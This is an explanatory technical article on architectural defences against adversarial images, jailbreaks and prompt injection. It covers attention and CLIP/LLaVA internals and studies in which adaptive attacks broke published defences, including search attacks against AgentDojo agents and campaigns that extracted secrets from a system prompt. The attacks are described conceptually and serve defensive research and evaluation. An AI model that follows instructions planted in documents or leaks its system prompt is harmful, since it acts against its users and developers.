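# Architectural defences against adversarial prompts in vision-language and text models

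## What adversarial prompts and architectural defences are

An adversarial prompt is a text or image input designed to cause an AI model to make a mistake or violate its instructions. It can be a photograph with changes too faint to see, or a sentence hidden in an email that an assistant will summarise. An architectural defence is a change to the model's computation meant to resist such inputs, whereas most deployed protections work outside the model.

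Adversarial prompts pose the greatest practical risk to language models that handle other people's text. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on such models, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) trace the weakness to one design choice, which is that any text in the model's input can in principle influence what the model does next. They list several working exploits, including one that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. They also report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly, since late 2025, that developers can contain this kind of attack but not solve it.

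### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position takes in information from other positions, and a small network that processes each position by itself. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, the transformer, for machine translation.

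The attention step follows one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. These vectors form the rows of Q, K and V. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax exponentiates each score in a row and divides it by the row's sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. A token's output is the average of the values under those weights. The length of a query or key is d. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large (their variance is d if the components are independent with variance one), and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training suffers. Dividing the scores by √d counteracts that.

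Suppose the input has three tokens, "Translate", "bonjour" and a colon, with made-up numbers and d = 4. The colon's query is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "Translate", (1, −1, 0, 0) for "bonjour" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for the colon, so the scores are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing these by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. If the tokens' values are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the output at the colon is about (0.58, 0.24), and most of it comes from the instruction "Translate".

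If an attacker replaces "bonjour" with a token that has the same value but the key (2, 2, 2, 2), the token's score rises to 8 and its weight to 0.844, while the weight of "Translate" drops to 0.114. The output becomes (−0.73, 0.04). One token from the text to be translated now dominates the output at the position from which the model continues. The formula has no term for where a token came from, so the layer computes weights for the user's instruction and for a stranger's text in the same way.

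In practice, an attention layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The original model had eight heads in each attention layer, with d = 64. Models that generate text also mask later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

### How models take in images

CLIP is a model with an image encoder and a text encoder that both produce vectors in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one) of the N true pairings and lowered that of the N² − N false ones.

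To classify an image, CLIP needs only the names of the classes. The user puts each name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text encoder turns the sentences into vectors t₁ to t_K. With f(x) for the vector of image x, the probability of class i is

p(i | x) = exp(s · cos(f(x), tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(f(x), tⱼ))

where s is a scale that CLIP learned in training, capped at 100. At that cap, a cosine of 0.30 for "cat" against 0.25 for "dog" already means 99.3% confidence in the cat. An attacker therefore has to shift the difference between two similarities by only a little more than 0.05 to reverse the answer. The wording of the text matters too. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, by using the template instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates.

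A large vision-language model answers in sentences instead of picking from a list. In LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, a CLIP image encoder converts the picture into a grid of feature vectors Z, and a learned matrix W maps each vector into the language model's word embedding space, giving H = W·Z. The language model then processes the columns of H as if they were tokens, together with the user's question. The image encoder stayed frozen during both stages of training. The first stage adjusted only W, on 595,000 image-text pairs, and the second adjusted W and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a 2026 introduction to the field, still presents this arrangement as the minimal template for such models.

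LLaVA's training left CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so any errors an adversarial image causes in the encoder reach the language model unfiltered. The projected image features are in the same sequence as the words and compete with them for attention weight.

### Three attacks

The oldest of these attacks makes small changes to an image's pixels. The attacker takes an image x with correct label y and looks for a nearby image z that the model gets wrong, with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Here ‖z − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the perturbation budget. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets each value move by one step, which nobody would notice. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one. The usual method computes how the model's error changes with each pixel, changes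 the image to increase the error, trims any changes that exceed the budget, and repeats.

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that ten such steps at ε = 1/255 cut an unprotected CLIP model's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on pet breeds, from 83.9% to 0.7% on dishes of food, and from 85.7% to 14.7% on general objects. Large vision-language models inherit the problem. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that LLaVA-1.5's average score over two captioning and two question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to about 2 when they attacked the images with ε = 2/255. They consider a third party who spreads altered pictures on the web. This attacker can change the pixels within the budget and wants the model to give either a wrong answer or a particular sentence. In one of their examples, at 4/255, LLaVA responded to a busy street scene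 with a link of the attacker's choosing. Computing the gradients takes white-box access, meaning the ability to read the model's weights, which anyone can do for CLIP because OpenAI published them.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, defines it as an attack through the user's own prompts that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. The user controls the whole message and wants content that the developer trained the model to refuse. The limit ε doesn't apply to text jailbreaks, because a word can't be altered slightly as a pixel can, and the attacker has nobody to hide the change from. Jailbreaks can also come as images, and Schlarmann and colleagues note that published visual jailbreaks allow much larger perturbations than their own setting does. Testing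 a defence at 2/255 may therefore reveal little about how well it resists them.

In prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider, neither the user nor the application's developer. Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as a triple: the system prompt s, in which the developer sets the rules; the user's message u; and data d, such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool outputs. The model should follow s and u and only process d. The attacker controls part of d and plants an instruction there for the model to carry out, usually at the expense of the user, who sees only that the assistant has forwarded the wrong email or recommended a fraudulent shop.

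Writers use the term "prompt injection" differently. Vassilev and colleagues call the outsider's attack indirect prompt injection, and use direct prompt injection for cases where users type something that overrides the developer's instructions. The plain term is best kept for the outsider's attack, because only there do the attacker and the user have different interests, and so only there could a record of each token's source help to tell them apart. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from 2026, notes that people often conflate jailbreaks and injections, and the two do overlap. Damianakis and Psounis attribute the overlap to the definitions, since a jailbreak is defined by its goal and target and an injection by how it works. A planted instruction that asks for forbidden content is therefore both, whereas one that makes a translation tool write computer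 code is only an injection, because it breaks the application's rules without asking for anything forbidden.

An image can show a readable instruction, which is an injection if an outsider supplied it, or it can carry a perturbation with no readable content, so the medium doesn't determine the type of attack either.

### What counts as an architectural defence

There are dozens of defences against these attacks, and most leave the model's design unchanged. An architectural defence changes the model's forward computation, the operations that turn an input into an output, or adds components to it in order to resist attack. As a rough test, a defence is architectural if it would change a diagram of the model that omits all the learned parameters.

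A warning in the system prompt, such as an instruction to disregard any commands found in documents, does not count as an architectural defence under this test, because it consists of ordinary tokens that compete for attention with the attacker's tokens under the formula above. An external filter, even one that is itself a capable model, does not count either, because it leaves the computation of the model it guards unchanged. Security systems that control which data an agent may pass to which tool are also excluded. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, describe these systems as operating outside the language model and as orthogonal to changes within it.

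Fine-tuning with special delimiter tokens falls narrowly outside the definition of an architectural defence. In this method, used by StruQ and SecAlign, the developer adds tokens to the vocabulary that mark the start and end of instruction and data blocks, then trains the model to ignore commands inside data blocks. The architecture stays the same apart from a few extra rows in the embedding table. A word enters the first layer with the same embedding whether it is in a data block or an instruction, so the model has to infer its status from the delimiters around it. The case is close because attention can carry the delimiters' information to every word in the block. Zverev and colleagues use a model with such delimiters as their baseline, which is the right comparison because an architectural change has to improve on this method enough to justify its extra complexity.

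The robust image encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues is a similar case. They retrained CLIP's image encoder so that the features of an attacked image stay close to those the original encoder gave for the clean one, then put it into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Although this replaces a part of LLaVA, the new encoder has the same layers as the old one and differs only in its weights, so the defence is adversarial training, not architecture. It remains the obvious alternative to any architectural defence against altered images.

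A learned prompt added to a frozen model counts as an architectural defence, though it is a borderline case. It consists of trainable vectors that the developer places in the input beside, or instead of, written words or image patches. Training adjusts these vectors on attacked images and leaves the original weights unchanged. The vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary, and they take part in the computation as an added component. However, Radford and colleagues note that CLIP's text vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier, which one can compute once and store. A trained text prompt therefore amounts to a different set of stored class vectors, and a sceptic could fairly call that a new classifier on the same encoder. The delimiter tokens are trained embeddings too, but they do little until fine-tuning has changed the weights around them, whereas the learned prompt is itself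 the defence and works on a model that is otherwise unchanged.

In *ProTransformer*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction. They call adversarial training and data augmentation "architecture-agnostic" and note that developers can combine these with changes to the transformer itself. An architectural defence is not necessarily strong, because an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, can search for inputs that defeat the altered computation, just as other attackers did for the original.

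### Where the defences act

Developers intervene at the prompt, at the attention weights or at the token's representation.

Prompt-level defences add learned vectors to the prompt and leave the model's layers unchanged. In CLIP, these vectors can replace the words "A photo of a" in the text prompt or be input alongside the image patches. Fu and Zhang list four such defences, three that tune only the text prompt and one that tunes text and image prompts together. The rest of the model stays frozen, so there are few parameters to train and store.

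Some defences change how much each token contributes to the attention average. Hou and colleagues observe that ordinary attention behaves like a least-squares estimate, in which a value far from the rest pulls the result towards itself. One version of their replacement multiplies the weight of token j by max(1/‖vⱼ − z‖ − 1/γ, 0), where vⱼ is the token's value, z the current output and γ a cut-off, and repeats the calculation up to three times. Values farther from the current output get less weight, and those beyond γ get none. The layer can be added to a trained model without further training.

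The toy example above shows a gap in this idea. The attacker's token drew most of the attention through its key, so the output had already moved to (−0.73, 0.04), close to the attacker's value of (−1, 0). Starting from that output, the correction would multiply the attacker's weight by a factor more than six times as large as the one for "Translate". An outlier rule protects against unusual values, but once a token has captured most of the attention, its value no longer looks unusual. An example with three invented tokens cannot establish how a real model with many heads and layers would behave, but it shows why it matters which part of the attention step a defence corrects.

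Developers can record a token's source in the vector that represents it. Zverev and colleagues leave the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and rotate those of data tokens by 90 degrees, two coordinates at a time, so that (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it. After fine-tuning, the model can use this difference to distinguish instructions from data from the first layer onward. The application supplies the role label, so an attacker cannot change the label by writing a fake delimiter into a document. This works only where the application knows each token's role in advance. An email program does, since the text of a received message is always data. A general chatbot often does not, because a user may paste a stranger's document into the same message as the request, and Zverev and colleagues do not resolve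 that case.

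## How a defence is tested, and why the attacker must adapt

A defence is robust in the worst case if no attack within the stated limits succeeds. For an image classifier c and a perturbation budget ε, an image x with label y passes only if c(z) = y for every z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of test images that pass. Nobody can try every z, so a tester runs a few attacks and measures the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy, because an untried attack may succeed on some of those images. For the same reason, the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the rate that the best attacker could achieve.

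Robust accuracy measured against a single attack can be much higher than worst-case robust accuracy. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half of the test images, but on different halves. Robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but zero against an attacker who picks the right one for each image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend taking the best attack on each image before averaging.

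Static attacks, which predate the defence, give an even weaker bound. A low success rate shows only that the defence stops those particular inputs, which a list of banned strings could also do. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and no restrictions except those in the threat model, such as the perturbation limit ε. If the developer then patches the defence, the attacker gets another turn, because the developer has to show that no attack within the threat model succeeds.

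### Hidden gradients in image defences

Most attacks on images follow the gradient, so a defence can look strong merely because it leaves them no usable gradient. This can be illustrated with a model that takes one number x, computes the score s(x) = 0.5 − x, and answers correctly while the score is positive. The clean input is x = 0.2, and the attacker's budget allows a change of up to 0.4. The slope of s is −1 everywhere, so the attacker lowers the score by raising x. At x = 0.6, the score is −0.1 and the model answers incorrectly.

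Now the developer rounds the score to two decimal places. The rounded score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. An attack that follows the gradient never leaves 0.2, and the model appears perfectly robust in the test. But the rounded score at 0.6 is still −0.1, and the same inputs fool the model as before. The attacker can estimate the slope by comparing the scores at 0.15 and 0.25, which are 0.35 and 0.25. Dividing the change of −0.1 by the distance of 0.1 gives a slope of −1 again. The attacker could also ignore the rounding and use the gradient of the original formula.

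Athalye and colleagues found this effect in seven of nine image defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. Some used operations with no gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the six, thermometer encoding, converted each colour value into a string of ones and zeros, so 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers had measured 50% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but used a smooth approximation to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to zero.

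By 2020 nearly all new image defences came with some adaptive test, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen they examined. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one. k-Winners-Take-All, for instance, replaced the network's activation function with one that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the input make the output jump. Its developers claimed 50.0% accuracy when it was combined with adversarial training and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step of their attack, and accuracy dropped to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves without the new function.

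Both of these defences altered the model's own computation. Architectural changes are especially likely to disturb gradients by accident, so a high score under a standard gradient attack is weak evidence that such a defence works.

### Twelve language model defences

Research on language models largely dropped these habits. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that adaptive testing is in a worse state for language models than it was for images a decade earlier, because developers reuse fixed collections of old jailbreaks and injections or run generic attacks with little compute. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, using the method they thought most likely to work against each. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

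All the attacks repeat a loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results, selecting the best and updating how new inputs are proposed. The loop takes four forms.

- Gradient attacks estimate which token replacements would make the desired output more likely. Nasr and colleagues find these unreliable for text and used them against one defence only.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes an input, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights towards whatever scored well. This attacker also received the methodology section of the paper that described the defence.
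- The search attack keeps a pool of candidates, which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites eight at a time, while another model grades each result from 1 to 10. It stops after 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Attack success exceeded 90% against most of the twelve defences. Three of them retrain the model and are the closest to architectural defences. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal states when it starts to produce harmful output, failed in 100% of cases on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. StruQ, which uses the delimiter tokens described earlier, failed in every case tested, where the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed phrase. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions inside data. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark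 that tests whether an assistant with tools follows planted instructions, but the search attack reached 96%.

Defences that only reword the prompt did no better. Attack success against two of them rose from as little as 1% under AgentDojo's static attacks to more than 95% under adaptive ones. Three of four external filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the same tool calls recur. Knowing this design raised an attacker's success rate on Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 95%.

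Human attackers still outperform automated attacks. On 29 scenarios that both the search attack and human participants attempted, the search attack succeeded in 69%, the best single participant in 75%, and the participants collectively in all of them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The newer results weaken that conclusion, since a general search loop broke many defences with little tailoring, but a failed automated attack is still poor evidence that a defence is safe.

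Some rows from Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo results show how little a static test can reveal. "Tasks completed" is the assistant's score on its ordinary work, and the median covers only scenarios where the attack eventually succeeded.

| Model | Added defence | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
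| Meta SecAlign 70B | none | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The static attack has a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini even with no added defence. A developer who tested a new defence on that model with that attack would report a perfect result even if the defence did nothing.

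The table also appears to conflict with the paper's conclusion that defences based on prompting add no robustness. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text with delimiters and tells the model to attend to it, lowered the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The drop may be noise, because single runs of the search vary a lot and the test had only 80 cases. In the human contest, Spotlighting made no consistent difference on the same model. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

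The success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because each was tested on its own benchmark against its own attacker. Some of the attackers also had generous feedback, whereas an outsider who plants text in somebody's email rarely sees the assistant's response, let alone a filter's confidence score, and would have to practise on a copy of the system. None of the twelve defences changes the model's forward computation, so the study did not test architectural defences in the strict sense. It still shows that doing well in static tests is no reason to trust such a defence.

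### Why training on fixed attacks fails

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign all learn from attacks prepared by heuristics and optimisation. Nasr and colleagues compare their failure with what happened to image models trained on fixed or weak perturbations. In that kind of training, each image x comes with a ready-made perturbation δ₀, and training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ℓ(x + δ₀, y; θ)]

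where ℓ is the model's error. The model can reduce this error by learning to recognise whatever is peculiar to δ₀, and that is no help against a different δ. Adversarial training in the full sense solves

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)]

Each time the weights change, the training program maximises the loss again by searching for a new perturbation that hurts the current model. A shortcut that works only against an earlier attack therefore stops helping.

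Two image defences from 2018 show that adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training. An adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues could not push it below its claimed accuracy. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80% at the same budget, but it had been trained against a weaker attack. Against the stronger one it kept only 30%, less than the network without the encoding.

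The training protects only against the kind of attack that the inner search covers. Athalye and colleagues note that training on small changes to every pixel gives limited robustness when the attacker measures the size of the change differently. Text is harder to defend because the search is much longer. A useful inner search for images can take ten gradient steps, whereas GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. Text also has no ε to limit the search. Many of the successful attacks on the retrained models imitated system-level messages, which are ordinary fluent text and look very different from an optimised string of odd tokens. Training inside the loop is therefore practical against altered images, but for language it has so far needed much more compute and given less complete protection.

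### Two more tests of injection defences

Several months before Nasr and colleagues' paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) described gradient-based attacks that broke eight defences. The tests used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and 100 cases in which an assistant reads a tool's output containing a planted instruction. On Vicuna, plain injections succeeded 56% of the time without a defence and 12% of the time after adversarial fine-tuning. When the attacker optimised a string against each defence, the success rate exceeded 50% for all eight defences on Vicuna and for the six also tested on Llama.

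Comparing optimised strings with and without adaptation to a defence isolates the effect of adaptation. Against a filter that rejects improbable text, strings optimised without regard to the filter succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna, while strings optimised to read naturally succeeded 76% of the time. Against a defence that paraphrases the incoming text, the rates on Llama were 8% for unadapted strings and 54% for adapted ones. Zhan and colleagues also tried each attack on the other defences, and in most cases the attack adapted to a defence did best against it. A developer who tests a defence with an attack adapted to a different one will therefore usually overestimate the defence's strength. Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access and tested each defence alone, so their results do not cover combined defences or closed models.

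*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how long defences hold against a persistent attacker. The attacker was the user, not an outsider, and tried to extract three secrets from the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking model sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, building on whatever had worked. The study ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations. An input filter failed at round 39, written security rules at round 49, delimiters around the user's text at round 84, a stated order of priority among instructions at round 247, and rules repeated at both ends of the prompt at round 277.

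Leak scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to almost complete disclosure within one round. After 25 rounds, the repeated rules had leaked in 0.4% of attacks, and those leaks contained only fragments of the instructions. By round 277, the attacker had the secrets. Extrapolating from the short run could not have predicted this. The order in which the defences broke is less certain, because the reported figures for each defence appear to come from a single long campaign.

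Deep and colleagues emphasise that a simple output filter, which blocks any response containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the scoring program detected leaks by matching exact text, much as the filter did, so both would have missed an encoded or reworded secret. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells security testing and recommends its own product in the paper. Deep and colleagues also claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but their data qualify this. With every defence except the output filter in place, 5,000 attacks produced 23 leaks, with a worst score of 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so by the study's own measure no secret got out.

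Developers can test their own defences against an attacker who adapts. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reports that one of his injection detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 once the attacker knew how it matched words.

### What an attacker's cost is worth

One reply to this is that a breakable defence can still be worth having. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow from classical security the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system. They argue that because real attackers have limited budgets, developers should aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

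Athalye and colleagues had rejected a version of this argument in 2018, writing that a defence does not increase robustness by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack requires, as it does in cryptography, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could do that computation in a day. The two sides are partly answering different questions: whether an adversarial input exists, which is a property of the model, and how much damage to expect, which also depends on who is attacking and what they stand to gain.

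*TRACE* (2026) gives the simplest measure of attacker effort. It divides the average effort per attempt by the success rate to get the expected effort per success, then divides that by the same figure for the undefended model. With made-up numbers, if an attempt on the undefended model takes 20 queries on average and 80% succeed, one success takes 25 queries. If a defence raises a static attack's effort to 60 queries per attempt and cuts its success rate to 30%, one success takes 200 queries and the ratio is 8. But a ratio from a static attack is as unreliable as a success rate from one. If an adaptive attack on the same defence needs 30 queries per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, one success takes about 33 queries and the ratio is only 1.3.

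Counting queries is a crude way to measure an attacker's effort, since one step of a gradient attack can take over a hundred times the computation of a single prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the floating-point operations used by the target model, any attacking model and the judge, and find the total at which 50% of attacks succeed. For GCG, that total rose from 20 trillion operations on the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 400 trillion on the one with 7 billion. For an attack that tries ready-made templates, it rose only from 8 to 23 trillion. An attacker will choose the attack that needs the least computation, here the templates, so the larger model's real gain is less than threefold. The runs stopped after ten steps, so where the results list the required computation as infinite, they show only that the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps.

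Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field. In July 2026, it cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but their lower bounds for those models imply that the cost varies more than a hundredfold between models. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so the estimates cover only one fairly simple method, and a cleverer attacker might pay less.

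The differences are large enough to matter to an amateur, which supports Ehghaghi and colleagues. But a universal jailbreak only has to be found once, so the difficulty of finding it protects models only until somebody publishes it. A defence is more useful if attackers must repeat the effort for each new target. By that standard, the known gains from retraining are small. In the AgentDojo results above, Meta SecAlign raised the median from 14 queries to 37, a difference few attackers would notice. Hiding the gradient is even less useful, because one researcher can work out a way around it with some thought, and later attackers can reuse that method.

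### Reading a robustness claim

- What may the attacker change, by how much, and with what access? "90% accuracy at ε = 8/255 with full white-box access" is a claim that others can test.
- Did someone design the attack after the defence was complete, and aim it at the whole defence? A standard attack run with default settings does not count.
- Did the attack run until it stopped improving? Twenty-five rounds, or forty gradient steps, may be too few.
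- Are there signs of hidden gradients? Athalye and colleagues list five: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss, a larger budget does not raise success, or an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%. Their absence proves little, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn.
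- Did the undefended model, and one with ordinary adversarial training, face an equally strong attack?
- How did the tester decide what counted as a success? Exact matching misses paraphrases, attackers can fool a model that acts as judge, and a defence may profit if the attack leaks the correct label to it.
- What happened to clean accuracy or ordinary tasks? PIGuard's gains in the table came with a fall in completed tasks from 74% to 39%.

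## Prompts trained and regularised against adversarial images

Adversarial prompt tuning applies the min-max training described above to a few vectors instead of a whole network. CLIP's weights θ stay fixed, and training changes only the learned prompt v:

min over v of E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; v, θ)]

As before, the inner step searches for the most damaging change δ, here against the current prompt. In the text version, the prompt is a row of learned vectors followed by the embedding of the class name. Each vector has 512 numbers, like an ordinary word embedding in CLIP, so sixteen vectors have 8,192 trainable numbers. That is few enough to train on a handful of labelled images, or "shots", per class.

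### One training step

Nearly all of these methods use projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterative pixel attack introduced earlier, for the inner step. "PGD-100" means PGD with a hundred steps. Li, Guan and colleagues, in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, give pseudo-code for their method, APT, in which one training step runs as follows.

1. The text encoder turns the current prompt and each class name into one vector per class.
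2. The attack adds random noise between −ε and ε to every colour value of the training image.
3. It takes three PGD steps, each of which moves every colour value by 2ε/3. At ε = 4/255 each move is about 2.7 colour levels, so a value already raised by 3 levels would reach 5.7, and the attack cuts it back to 4.
4. The model classifies the attacked image, and the training program computes how the error changes with the prompt vectors.
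5. It moves the prompt vectors slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The next batch of images faces an attack on the new prompt.

The attack's gradient depends on the class vectors and therefore on the prompt. Li and colleagues measured this effect by fixing the model's prompt and varying the one the attacker used to compute gradients. When the model and the attacker both used "a photo of a", accuracy under attack averaged 10.4% over 11 datasets, compared with 13.6% when the attacker used random letters instead. Using the model's own prompt gave the strongest attack for five of the six prompts they tried, and for the sixth it was within 0.06 points of the strongest. An attack that ignores a learned prompt will therefore make the defence look better than it is.

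The same holds in training. Li and colleagues also tried computing every attack against "a photo of a", which saves time because the attacked images never change. The resulting prompts were much less robust than those trained against attacks on the current prompt.

### What a text prompt can and cannot correct

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with text vectors, so changing the text can alter the effect of an attack on the image encoder. The text vectors determine which differences between image features affect the classification.

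Take an encoder that outputs only two numbers, with invented values. It maps a photo of a cat to (0.3, 0.2). Within the budget, an attacker can shift the first number by up to 0.5 but the second by only 0.1. The handwritten prompt gives the text vectors (0.8, 0.6) for "cat" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "dog", which differ only in the first number. On the clean photo, the dot products are 0.36 for cat and −0.12 for dog. The attacker moves the features to (−0.2, 0.1), and the scores become −0.10 and 0.22, so the model answers "dog". (CLIP also divides by the length of the image vector, but that does not change which class wins.)

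Now suppose training moves the text vectors to (0.6, 0.8) for cat and (0.6, −0.8) for dog. They differ only in the second number, which the attacker can barely change. The attacked photo scores −0.04 for cat and −0.20 for dog, so it is correctly classified as cat. But cat's lead on the clean photo shrinks from 0.48 to 0.32.

If the attacker could shift the second number by 0.3, no text vectors would help, because the features could reach (−0.15, −0.1), exactly opposite in direction to the original. Reversing an image vector reverses the order of any two scores, so a pair of text vectors that classifies the clean photo correctly must misclassify the attacked one. More generally, if an attacked cat and a clean dog have the same features, the model will give them the same label whatever the prompt.

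Text prompts alone seem to give an ordinary CLIP encoder little protection. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, trained text prompts on attacked images for a standard CLIP model with the ViT-B/16 image encoder. Robust accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 1/255 averaged 3.86% over 11 datasets. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder it was 38.0%, compared with 73.5% for their own method, which also adds learned vectors, called visual prompts, to the image encoder. The encoder's attention processes these vectors alongside the image patches, so they can change the image features.

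### The first methods

AdvPT, described by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, is the simplest version. It attacks each training image once, with ten PGD steps at 8/255, stores the resulting image features, then discards the image encoder and fits 32 text vectors to the stored features. Zhang and colleagues report that this is more than a hundred times faster than ordinary adversarial training. With ViT-B/16, accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures under PGD-40 at ε = 16/255 rose from 6.6% with handwritten prompts to 19.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 66.1% to 69.1%. On seven other datasets, a linear classifier trained on clean images scored only 4% to 14% under the same attack, so extra training data alone does not explain the gain in robustness.

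However, the threat model assumes that the attacker has both encoders but does not know the tuned prompt. The PGD attack pushes the image features away from their original values without using the text, and AdvPT's prompt was trained on features displaced in almost the same way. Zhang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that set their step sizes automatically, and aimed it at the match between image and text. AdvPT scored below 30% on all eight datasets under this attack. Luo and colleagues, whose text-only prompts reached 3.86% at a sixteenth of the budget, describe AdvPT's defence as easily bypassed. The 19.9% is best read as a score against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

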